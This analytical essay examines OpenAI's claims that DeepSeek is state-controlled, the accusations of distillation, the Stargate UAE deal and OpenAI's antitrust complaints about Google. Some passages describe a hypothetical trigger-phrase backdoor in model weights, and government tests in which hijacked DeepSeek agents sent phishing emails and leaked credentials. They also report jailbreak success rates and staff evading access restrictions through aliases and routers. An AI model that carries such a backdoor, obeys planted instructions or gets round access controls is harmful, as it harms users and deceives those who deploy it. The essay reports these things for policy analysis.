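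A shareholder without votes can still have influence, particularly if it also supplies phone networks or banking. DeepSeek is therefore closer to the state than it was when Lehane called it state-controlled. American policy may have contributed to this, because export controls help keep Nvidia's chips scarce in China. During the four months of fundraising, the price there of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what it cost in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly for that reason, and a company that has to pay such prices needs rich backers.

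### Does the government direct it?

In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and the Communist Party's newspaper put the meeting on its front page. Radio Free Asia took DeepSeek's official recognition as a sign of support "at the highest level". But the meeting is weak evidence about who directed R1's development, because the newspaper's report appeared on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1, and governments everywhere consult successful business people.

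News reports in March 2025 described limits on foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff. If officials imposed these limits, they would be better evidence of state direction than a meeting, because a private company normally sets its own rules on staff travel. They would still be a way to keep knowledge in China rather than to choose what DeepSeek builds. OpenAI also tightened control over its staff that year to prevent leaks, though its employees could leave the country.

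The House investigators listed other connections. Liang had studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, and his companies had ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that China's science ministry considers strategically important. It would be hard to find a leading Chinese AI company without such connections. The Jamestown Foundation argued that looking for individual links to the state misses the wider network around the company, where officials may not need to give orders because universities, grants and official honours already push everyone in the same direction. That may well be true, but it describes shared interests across the whole of Chinese technology, and gives no reason to single out DeepSeek.

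Jiang, Cao and colleagues recalled in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative* that Liang's trading business, High-Flyer, was under growing regulatory pressure in 2022. That January, it publicly denied that its trades had caused a fall in Chinese shares. The episode counts against the idea that High-Flyer was a favoured arm of the state, but it also shows how vulnerable Liang is if officials turn against him, and since then he has had good reason to anticipate their wishes.

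In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the Chinese military was using a DeepSeek model that Nvidia's engineers had helped to develop (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Military use matters for chip policy, but it is weak evidence of state control, because DeepSeek releases its model weights for free and any army can download them.

### User data and Chinese law

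Lehane's claim about demands for user data is the best supported of the five. The House Select Committee on China cited four laws: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The intelligence law is especially broad, requiring organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. American companies also receive legal demands for data, but they can challenge them before independent judges, which a company in Hangzhou has little hope of doing.

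By its own account, DeepSeek sends its app's data to China. The data includes chat histories, device details and the way a person types. The committee also reported that the app sent much of this without proper encryption, and that researchers at Feroot Security had found code in the web login page linking it to China Mobile. In its summary, the committee wrote that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, but in its detailed findings it acknowledged that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed".

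In February 2025, after several countries had restricted the app, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This does not contradict Lehane, who objected to what Chinese law permits. The committee did not describe any demand that officials had made to DeepSeek, but its evidence shows that they have the power to make one. That power gives users with sensitive information good reason to avoid the app, even if officials have never used it against DeepSeek.

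Lehane went further when he wrote that DeepSeek used the data to train systems for the CCP. His wording is awkward, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* instead took OpenAI to mean that the government would receive the data and could then develop AI with it. Lehane offered no evidence for either reading. Many AI companies train on their users' conversations, and the Chinese government can use whatever DeepSeek releases. OpenAI needed to show that DeepSeek builds systems at the Party's request or gives it models that others cannot get. The allegation about the Chinese military comes closest, but it concerns who used a model after its release.

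Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government seems to have answered OpenAI's filing point by point. Three days after Lehane sent it, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presented it as allegations by an American company that wanted its government to act against DeepSeek.

### The app and the downloaded weights

Lehane's claims about data apply only when people use DeepSeek's app or paid service, which send their text to DeepSeek's servers. People can also download the model's weights and run them on their own computer or a rented one. The weights are a file of numbers, with no instructions for contacting China. The model only takes in text and produces text, so any data that leaves the machine is sent by other software.

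Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that OpenAI did not make clear whether its warnings about "models" concerned the online service, the open models or both. He pointed out that the open models contain no mechanism for passing user data to the Chinese government. Lehane did not distinguish between the two when he wrote that DeepSeek was state-controlled and "freely available", and that its users therefore gave up their privacy. The open models' weights are more freely available than the service, and people who run them privately do not give up their privacy in that way.

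The American government itself relies on this difference. In April 2026 its testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro by running the weights on Nvidia chips in the cloud, so it did not need to send its private test questions to Hangzhou (CAISI, 2026).

Lehane's comparison with Huawei fits DeepSeek's app better than its weights. A country that buys telecoms equipment depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates for years, and the manufacturer could add something harmful in any update. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it, though the worry about updates returns if a business routinely installs each new DeepSeek model. Repetition does not make the argument wrong, but Mueller complained at the Internet Governance Project that it had become a "tiresome trope", now in its third version after Huawei and TikTok.

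Running the weights privately also does not remove anything DeepSeek may have trained into them. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then to write insecure code. Users would have trouble finding such a back door, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of weights, and tests are unlikely to include the right phrase. This is the most serious version of Lehane's warning about manipulation, and it applies whether people run the weights themselves or use the app.

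### Censorship, weaknesses and sabotage

DeepSeek's models do censor political subjects. The House committee cited a test by the company Promptfoo in which the chatbot altered or suppressed its response to 85% of questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. It found that filters on DeepSeek's service delete some answers before users see them, and that the model itself has learnt biases. People who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid the filters, but the biases remain.

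Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's censorship is evidence that the state can shape its models and does so by law. It does not show that officials have a special arrangement with DeepSeek, because the same rules bind its Chinese competitors. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found rates of censorship similar to DeepSeek's in Chinese, but relatively little censorship in English, Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, was the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested.

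The committee drew a much broader conclusion, arguing that because outsiders could not see how much control Beijing exercised, DeepSeek's "outputs must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". This fails as a factual argument because it treats a lack of information as proof of control. It is still a reasonable rule for a defence ministry choosing software, since trusting the wrong supplier could do enormous harm.

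CAISI, part of the federal standards institute NIST, published the most detailed official tests of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
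| Following malicious instructions while acting as an agent | 12 times as likely, on average | Baseline |
| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives | 4 times as many | Baseline |
| Average cost for similar performance | Baseline | 35% lower for one American model |

In the first of these tests, an AI agent carrying out a task came across instructions designed to divert it. In a simulation, agents built on R1-0528 sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model on both tests.

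These results support Lehane's warning that building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure is risky, but not the suggestion that Beijing is responsible. An agent that obeys any attacker is badly defended, but this is unlikely to be sabotage, because the agent would also obey American hackers attacking Chinese users. The agency's main findings did not include a deliberate back door, although its tests could have missed one.

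Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that DeepSeek repeated Party talking points in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, and that the bias was in the model's weights. Propaganda at four times the American rate is therefore still a small share of answers. The committee's 85% is much higher because it measured how often the chatbot avoided or changed its answers to questions selected for being sensitive.

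The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the agency to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the agency should have tested more open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, and older American ones. He thought DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training. The agency did compare DeepSeek with one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but that is a small sample.

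A later test by CAISI (2026) fits his explanation. In July 2026 the agency found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese models the agency had evaluated. If companies under the same government differ this much, DeepSeek's weaknesses probably come from its own choices. The agency added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if it tests well.

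### What OpenAI said about distillation

Much better evidence supports another of OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, that it used distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI began complaining about this privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

The House committee quoted OpenAI's account that April. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs", which record how a model works through a problem. These outputs are more useful for training than answers alone because a new model can learn to imitate the steps. OpenAI also wrote that the employees had used its models to grade other models' responses and to filter and transform training data. Using a model for grading saves a laboratory the cost of hiring human graders. R1 also used phrases and reasoning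 patterns that resembled those of OpenAI's models.

The resemblance to ChatGPT is the weakest part of this evidence. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model trained on it might pick up ChatGPT's habits without anyone intending it. Records of particular accounts' activity are far stronger evidence, but OpenAI holds those records and had an interest in the outcome. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had hidden their identities using aliases, dozens of accounts and "international banking channels". It called the distillation "unlawful" in its summary, but the rule it showed DeepSeek breaking was in OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use the company's outputs to develop competing models. Breaking a contract can be unlawful, but it is different from stealing a company's files.

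In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted OpenAI as saying it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions". These methods involved third-party routers, services that pass on a customer's requests and so conceal their origin. The employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, according to Just Security. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

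Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, described similar behaviour by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Just Security's comparison, DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and used Anthropic's Claude to score answers during training, while Moonshot sought help with agents and using software tools. MiniMax ran the largest operation, with over 13 million exchanges, and focused on tools and programming. OpenAI and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to complain, but the charge is much more credible because they reported the same behaviour separately.

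The White House adopted the charge on 23 April 2026 in a memo titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models," which Rep. Latta's office cites by title and date. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, named China and other foreign actors. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that distillation could produce models that appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that it let copiers remove safety protections.

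CAISI's test of V4 Pro that month fits the first part of his warning. V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it was about eight months behind on the agency's own set, which included unpublished questions. Distillation might cause such a gap if copying improved performance mainly on familiar kinds of problems, but so might the common practice of reporting one's best results.

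### Is copying evidence of state control?

FDD, a Washington research group that favours a hard line on Beijing, wrote that the February memo showed "China's reliance on model distillation" to get round American chip controls (FDD 2026). This treats one company's conduct as national policy. The point about chips is reasonable, because a laboratory short of computing power has more to gain from using someone else's results. But that gives DeepSeek a motive of its own, which it would have without any government involvement.

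Copying is evidence of state control only if a state-controlled company would be more likely to do it than an independent one. An independent company under pressure to catch up would also be very likely to copy, so DeepSeek's copying is weak evidence of state control. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax chose different targets, which suggests three businesses improving their own products rather than a government programme, though a government could also have divided up the work. Better evidence of state involvement would be an official instruction, help from an intelligence service or delivery of the results to a state laboratory. OpenAI reported none of these in the parts of its letters that the committee and the press quoted.

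Lehane made a similar leap in the March filing. He wrote that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and said this reflected the CCP's view of American property rights. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had done little safety training. Beijing may well welcome Chinese companies copying American models, and it has little reason to punish them. Here again the companies' and the state's interests align, which could make the copying harder to stop than if a single official had ordered it.

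Many people also found it hard to sympathise with OpenAI because it had trained its own models on other people's work. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that newspapers, artists and authors were suing OpenAI, and that critics accused it of plagiarising news sites, many of them behind paywalls. Lehane defended this training by arguing that a model only learns patterns from the works. DeepSeek could defend its use of ChatGPT's answers almost as well with the same argument.

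OpenAI can point to two differences between DeepSeek's distillation and its own use of publishers' work. DeepSeek's employees had accepted terms that forbade distillation, and OpenAI says they disguised themselves to continue it. A distilled model also competes directly with the model it came from, whereas a chatbot doesn't compete directly with a newspaper. Publishers can reply that a paywall is also a condition of access, and that people who get the news from ChatGPT may stop paying for a newspaper. The alleged deception is the stronger difference, because it would be wrong even if courts decided that all training on public text was fair use.

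The objection therefore weakens OpenAI's claim to be defending intellectual property on principle, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's observations were false, and it has no bearing on who controls DeepSeek. A company can copy its competitors, obey its country's censorship laws and accept state money while its founder still makes the decisions, and on the evidence up to November 2026, that best describes DeepSeek.

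## OpenAI's deals with foreign governments

In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek was dangerous partly because the Chinese government controlled it. Two months later OpenAI began seeking partnerships with foreign governments. The first to sign was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, so the deal is a hard case for deciding what "democratic AI" requires.

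### What OpenAI offers and asks

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a branch of its Stargate data-centre programme. It wanted ten projects in the first phase, each with a country or region, and offered partners:

- help with building data centres on their own territory, so that their data could stay there;
- a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture;
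- continued spending on security for the models and the buildings;
- a national start-up fund, with money from OpenAI as well as local investors.

In return, partners would invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI addressed its offer to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", a preference a government can express just by choosing an American supplier. It did not ask partners to hold elections or have independent courts.

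OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples closely followed the three principles Lehane had set out in March. It also said that respecting human rights was critical, and it mentioned "global democratic input" as something to explore in future. In 2023, OpenAI had used "democratic" to mean only that kind of input.

### Stargate UAE

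In mid-May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. On 22 May, OpenAI and five other companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster inside the campus. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would run it, Nvidia would supply the chips, and Cisco would provide network security, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE project*. The Japanese investor SoftBank was also a partner.

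The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. It added that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

The Emirati president attended the launch with the crown princes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to his official website (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, 2025). His brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, also attended. Fortune (2024) reported that Tahnoon controlled the company. G42, OpenAI's own partner, fits the description "state-controlled" much better than DeepSeek, which OpenAI had described that way although the known evidence pointed to control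 by its founder.

In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the AI campus because of the Iran war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Iran had named the site as a target. The UAE now wanted a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of ten square miles (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). In December, the first phase was reported complete, with two buildings and 200 megawatts of capacity (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). OpenAI had promised that much for 2026, but it is only a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the original campus plan.

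### Whom the security conditions protect

OpenAI published its security terms for foreign projects five days before the launch. The terms matter because running a model in Abu Dhabi requires putting its weights on chips there, in a data center that a foreign official's company built.

OpenAI said it would protect the models with cryptography and hardware security features, which can keep weights unreadable even to people with physical access to the machines. Nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks of each new model before deployment, because some models might be too dangerous for some sites. It was consulting American officials, including those who oversee export controls.

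These conditions partly answer Aschenbrenner's objection to building major data centres in dictatorships, though a government could still seize the chips. They protect OpenAI's property and American security, but none of them protects Emiratis from their own government. OpenAI listed three principles behind its foreign projects: keeping its lead in technology, building a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America.

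### Would the UAE pass the March test?

Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100 and rates it "Not Free", as the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'* pointed out. In March, Lehane had proposed that the best export terms go to countries that used AI to promote "more freedoms" for their citizens. The proposal never became policy, but OpenAI could have applied the same test to its own partners.

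Under a generous reading, the UAE could pass the test. The test requires *more* freedoms, so a country can start from a very low level, and access to ChatGPT makes people freer to learn and get advice. But then almost any government that allows a good chatbot would pass, including China, which allows DeepSeek.

Under a stricter reading, the government would have to use AI to widen its citizens' freedoms, or at least refrain from using it to narrow them. The Emirati government's record here is poor. In *OpenAI's Pitch to Trump*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2025) recalled that in 2019 Reuters exposed a team of mercenary hackers who worked for Emirati intelligence under Tahnoon and had broken into the devices of people around the world, including Americans. The hacking came years before the deal and had nothing to do with OpenAI, but it is relevant to whether Tahnoon's government would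 use AI to watch people. OpenAI announced no Emirati promise about surveillance or free speech.

Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned the idea of democratising AI through governments. In The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, she said that "human rights accrue to humans", not governments. She argued that a company serving a state that denies its citizens free expression helps that state consolidate control. This argument is too sweeping when applied to a chatbot that helps with homework or medical questions, but it is a serious objection to giving the state its own chatbot.

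### The case for working with Abu Dhabi

Lehane defended the foreign projects in *A false choice is threatening America's lead on AI*, an op-ed published in The Hill on 27 May 2025. He wrote that only the United States and China could shape the future of AI, but that the world "is not divided neatly into allies and adversaries". He argued that many countries were still deciding which kind of AI to adopt, and that OpenAI could offer them "a meaningful alternative". His position is more flexible than Altman's July 2024 claim that there was no third option, because it makes room for countries that are neither democratic nor committed to Beijing.

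The full argument is that a country that builds on American technology will not build on Chinese technology, and that its dependence on America will then pull it towards American values. OpenAI supported the second claim with a historical comparison in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), which was addressed to Europe. The company wrote that the United States and Europe had built the world's "financial rails" and had spread democratic values by doing so.

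There is decent evidence for the first part. In February 2024, while American officials worried about the UAE's links to China, G42's chief executive said the company would scale back its presence in China. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from a Georgetown University research centre, described the Gulf agreements as aligning important digital infrastructure with American technology in a region where China had made inroads. The alignment need not be complete, since a country with American data centres can still download Chinese models, but even partial dependence gives Washington leverage. The Financial Times piece warned partner governments that their "sovereign" data centres would turn out to depend on Washington if it ever used access to technology as a weapon.

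The second part is much weaker. The UAE has used those financial rails for decades and still scores 18 out of 100. Leverage also changes a government's behaviour only if someone is willing to use it. Washington had reasons not to press the UAE on civil liberties, including an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and OpenAI had financial reasons of its own.

### Altman and Gulf money

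Biddle asked OpenAI how a partnership with an autocracy fitted its mission of spreading democratic values. The company referred him to Lehane's op-ed, in which Lehane had written that "Authoritarian regimes would be excluded." This seems inconsistent with the deal OpenAI had signed five days before the op-ed appeared, unless "authoritarian" meant China and the countries aligned with it. OpenAI's March filing would have completely excluded only those countries.

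Biddle noted that the government of Abu Dhabi was one of Stargate's financial backers. He also quoted a tweet of 23 May in which Altman called Tahnoon "a dear personal friend" and a great supporter of OpenAI. The Intercept was not neutral, since it was suing OpenAI over copyright, but Altman's tweet was public.

The same article quotes Altman's answer to an interviewer who asked in 2015 why OpenAI wanted to share AI instead of keeping it in America. If only one person could have it, he said, how would anyone choose between "Google or the U.S. government or the Chinese government or ISIS"? He gave one audience the same reason to fear both of OpenAI's later rivals, Google and the Chinese government, and he applied it to the American government too. The objection would also apply to a Gulf monarchy, although the UAE is getting the use of OpenAI's models and not sole control of them.

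In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz wrote about Altman's "entanglements in the Gulf" in their New Yorker investigation. A Lawfare interview by Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) listed them among the national security concerns that the investigation exposed. The ties predate the phrase "democratic AI". In February 2024, five months before his op-ed, Altman was seeking Gulf investors for a plan to make chips. He also suggested that month that the UAE could be a testing ground for AI regulation and was well placed to lead the discussion of global rules, Fortune reported.

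Sam Altman had been raising money in the United Arab Emirates since 2023 (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). In October 2025 MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation. By November 2026 OpenAI had signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

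OpenAI says in its principles for national security work that it may suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from OpenAI's values. In the UAE, it has a conflict of interest because it would be judging an investor. None of this proves that OpenAI used the label "democratic" in return for money.

### ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi and Estonia

Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The new version would use the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. Someone who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would adjust the existing model through post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves, because of the cost of training a new one.

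The public in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT, minus any content that Emirati law prohibits. DeepSeek likewise obeys Chinese law on what its models may say, but the two companies differ in what they tell users about the restrictions. On the day Albergotti's story appeared, OpenAI published its rules for local versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). When ChatGPT leaves something out because the law requires it, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Local versions may change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts".

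A chatbot that took the monarchy's side without admitting it would break these rules. But the rules may not cover the Emirati version, because OpenAI applied them to services it provides directly to consumers, and that version is for officials. A shorter list of prohibitions, which includes mass surveillance, persecution and manipulation, applies to every use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's national security principles also rule out mass domestic surveillance, but they define it partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. In an absolute monarchy, the ruler who wants the surveillance can also authorise it, without the legislature and courts that could refuse in a democracy. OpenAI partly recognised this problem, writing that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment should not settle the question by itself. But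 the principles cover only national security and law enforcement, not data centres or chatbots for ordinary office work.

Estonia, a parliamentary democracy, is testing a local version of ChatGPT for students, which OpenAI adapted to the country's curriculum and teaching methods. A school pilot is far smaller than a data-centre campus, so the two are comparable only in how OpenAI adapts its product. OpenAI's published rules for this adaptation are the same for both countries. The local laws that ChatGPT has to follow are different, and Estonians can vote out the legislators who write theirs.

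### What "democratic" describes

If "democratic" described the partner's government, it would fit Estonia but not the UAE. Lehane's statement about excluding authoritarian regimes was the closest OpenAI came to setting a condition on the partner's government, and the UAE deal contradicts it on any ordinary meaning of "authoritarian".

The terms of use fit the "democratic" description better, since they forbid some of what people fear from authoritarian AI. However, OpenAI published its rules for local versions of ChatGPT more than eight months after it said Stargate UAE was rooted in democratic values, so those rules cannot be the reason it described the project that way. The rules also allow local censorship as long as ChatGPT discloses it.

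The supplier's nationality best explains OpenAI's use of "democratic" in these deals. It accounts for the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI", the coordination with Washington, the requirement to invest in Stargate and the acceptance of a monarchy that was moving away from China. OpenAI told prospective partners that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, doubted this because he thought democracy was faltering in the United States. His objection also weakens the label itself if "democratic" means American.

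By that definition, Musk's AI is also democratic. According to the Financial Times piece, Musk had tried to force his company xAI into the UAE deal. OpenAI described foreign governments as choosing between America and China, but one of the rivals trying to join the deal in Abu Dhabi was an American company run by an OpenAI co-founder.

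## Google as OpenAI's rival after 2024

xAI was neither OpenAI's only American competitor in 2025 nor its largest. On 22 April, forty days after Lehane urged the White House to help American AI beat China's, Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, testified for the US Justice Department in its case against Google. OpenAI had left Google out of its national-security appeals to the government, but it still complained about Google to judges and competition regulators.

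### What OpenAI wanted from Google

The Justice Department and a group of states had sued Google over its dominance of online search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist, and in spring 2025 he held hearings on what to do about it. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying phone makers and others to feature its search engine, and share search data with competitors. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) describes Turley's testimony in detail.

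OpenAI needed a good search engine because a language model's training data includes nothing after a cutoff date, and its answers sometimes contain fabrications. A chatbot is more accurate if it looks up web pages before it answers, which engineers call grounding. Turley said there was a "huge quality difference" between Google's search engine and the one ChatGPT relied on. He did not name the supplier, but Business Standard reported that ChatGPT uses technology from Microsoft's Bing.

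OpenAI first asked Google for access to its search API, which lets other companies' software send it queries, in July, apparently of 2024. Google declined in August because the arrangement would involve too many competitors. If that year is right, OpenAI sought Google's help in the same month that Altman's op-ed on democratic AI appeared.

The US Department of Justice (2025) pointed out in its proposed findings that Google already supplied Meta with a search API made for its AI models. Anthropic asked for a similar deal around October 2024. According to the department, Google recognised that it would strengthen its competitors, since its own Gemini chatbot also relied on Google Search. The department wrote these findings to win its case, but based them on testimony and documents from Google.

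Turley also wanted data from Google's index of web pages and from its users' queries. He said this would help OpenAI build its own index faster, especially for unusual questions. Even with the data, he thought OpenAI would need about five years to compete with Google in search, and he admitted that he had "consistently underestimated how hard this problem is".

Turley's other complaint was that no Android phone maker had agreed to preinstall ChatGPT, which he said "was not a lack of trying". He thought potential partners knew that OpenAI could never pay as much as Google. He also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if Google had to sell it.

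Google's lawyer, Kenneth Smurzynski, argued that OpenAI had done very well without this help. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 85% of the chatbot website market in 2024, not counting mobile use. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and it had beaten Google to a deal that put ChatGPT inside the iPhone's Siri assistant. Turley conceded that OpenAI had grown this much without paying for distribution. His strongest evidence was therefore about search quality, where OpenAI depended on others.

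Judge Mehta granted part of what the government wanted in an opinion published by the US Department of Justice. He ordered Google to disclose information about its index, share some user data and supply search results to competitors, but refused to make it sell Chrome. OpenAI then tried to influence the final wording. *OpenAI Seeking Rejected DOJ Search Fixes, Google Says* (Koenig, 2025) reported that Google asked the judge to keep OpenAI out, arguing that OpenAI was too late and wanted help with grounding that he had already rejected.

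That attempt is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than Turley's testimony, because OpenAI chose to get involved in November, while Turley was answering questions from the government's lawyers. The final judgment came on 5 December 2025. By October 2026 both sides had appealed and were still arguing over a standard contract for supplying search results, according to the list of filings on the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* page.

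### The plan for a "super assistant"

The case also made public part of an internal OpenAI plan for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become a "super assistant" for most of what people do online. It listed Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as competitors in the near term. *What’s OpenAI really building?* (Gülen, 2025) adds Meta AI to the list. In the longer term, OpenAI expected to compete with search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people".

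OpenAI considered another company a bigger threat than Google, but that company's name is blacked out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* quotes OpenAI's reasoning that the company "poses the biggest threat" because it could build an assistant into its products without endangering its existing business. Google would face that risk because it makes its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce that income. Tom's Guide guessed that the hidden name was Meta, and The Decoder guessed xAI's Grok.

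The published parts of the plan mention no Chinese company. However, OpenAI wrote that it was "looking ahead to 2025", so it probably drew up the plan before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The ChatGPT team also had little reason to use a product plan to discuss who should control AGI. The plan is therefore good evidence of which companies OpenAI thought might take its users, but weak evidence of whom its leaders feared most.

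In the plan, OpenAI warned of "powerful incumbents who will leverage their distribution to advantage their own products". It wanted these companies to open their search indexes to AI assistants, and it supported rules that would let people choose ChatGPT as their default assistant.

Turley had to confirm a line in the plan about ChatGPT having "what we need to win", which he said he had written to inspire his team. MLex's *Google says search deals not holding back new generation of AI competition* (2025) reports that Google cited the line as evidence that AI competition was healthy. As further evidence, Google named DeepSeek in the same statement as one of the well-funded services that were rapidly gaining users. OpenAI was warning the White House about DeepSeek at the time.

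Musk's company xAI also cited the plan when it sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had an "incentive to protect its monopoly" in chatbots, and that its exclusive deal with Apple kept Grok off the iPhone (xAI, 2025). Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to prevent one company from dominating AI, was now accusing it of dominating part of the market. xAI stood to gain if the court agreed, as OpenAI had stood to gain from the case against Google.

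### The meeting in Brussels

On 24 September 2025 OpenAI's representatives met the office of Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) reported, based on notes of the meeting, that OpenAI described "difficulties" in "competing with entrenched companies". The company asked regulators to stop large platforms from locking in their customers, and said access to important data was essential for competition. Its concerns covered several markets, including cloud computing and app development.

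The quoted minutes do not name the entrenched companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI meant Google, Microsoft and Apple. When the meeting became public in October, OpenAI said it had only repeated its public statements about competition, particularly those made in connection with antitrust investigations of Google (Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025)). So OpenAI confirmed that Google was at least one of the companies it had in mind.

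If the source is right that OpenAI's complaint also covered Microsoft and Apple, OpenAI was complaining about its own partners. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Apple was using ChatGPT in its devices, as AppleInsider noted. The complaint was therefore about any company that owned the phones, browsers or cloud services through which people reach AI.

In the meeting and the court case, OpenAI talked about Google to officials who could force Google to change. This counts against the simplest version of the audience explanation, in which OpenAI talked about China to officials and about Google only to its staff and backers. OpenAI's requests also fit one of Lehane's principles of democratic AI, a market with free and fair competition, although he did not mention Google when he explained the principles to the White House.

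### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

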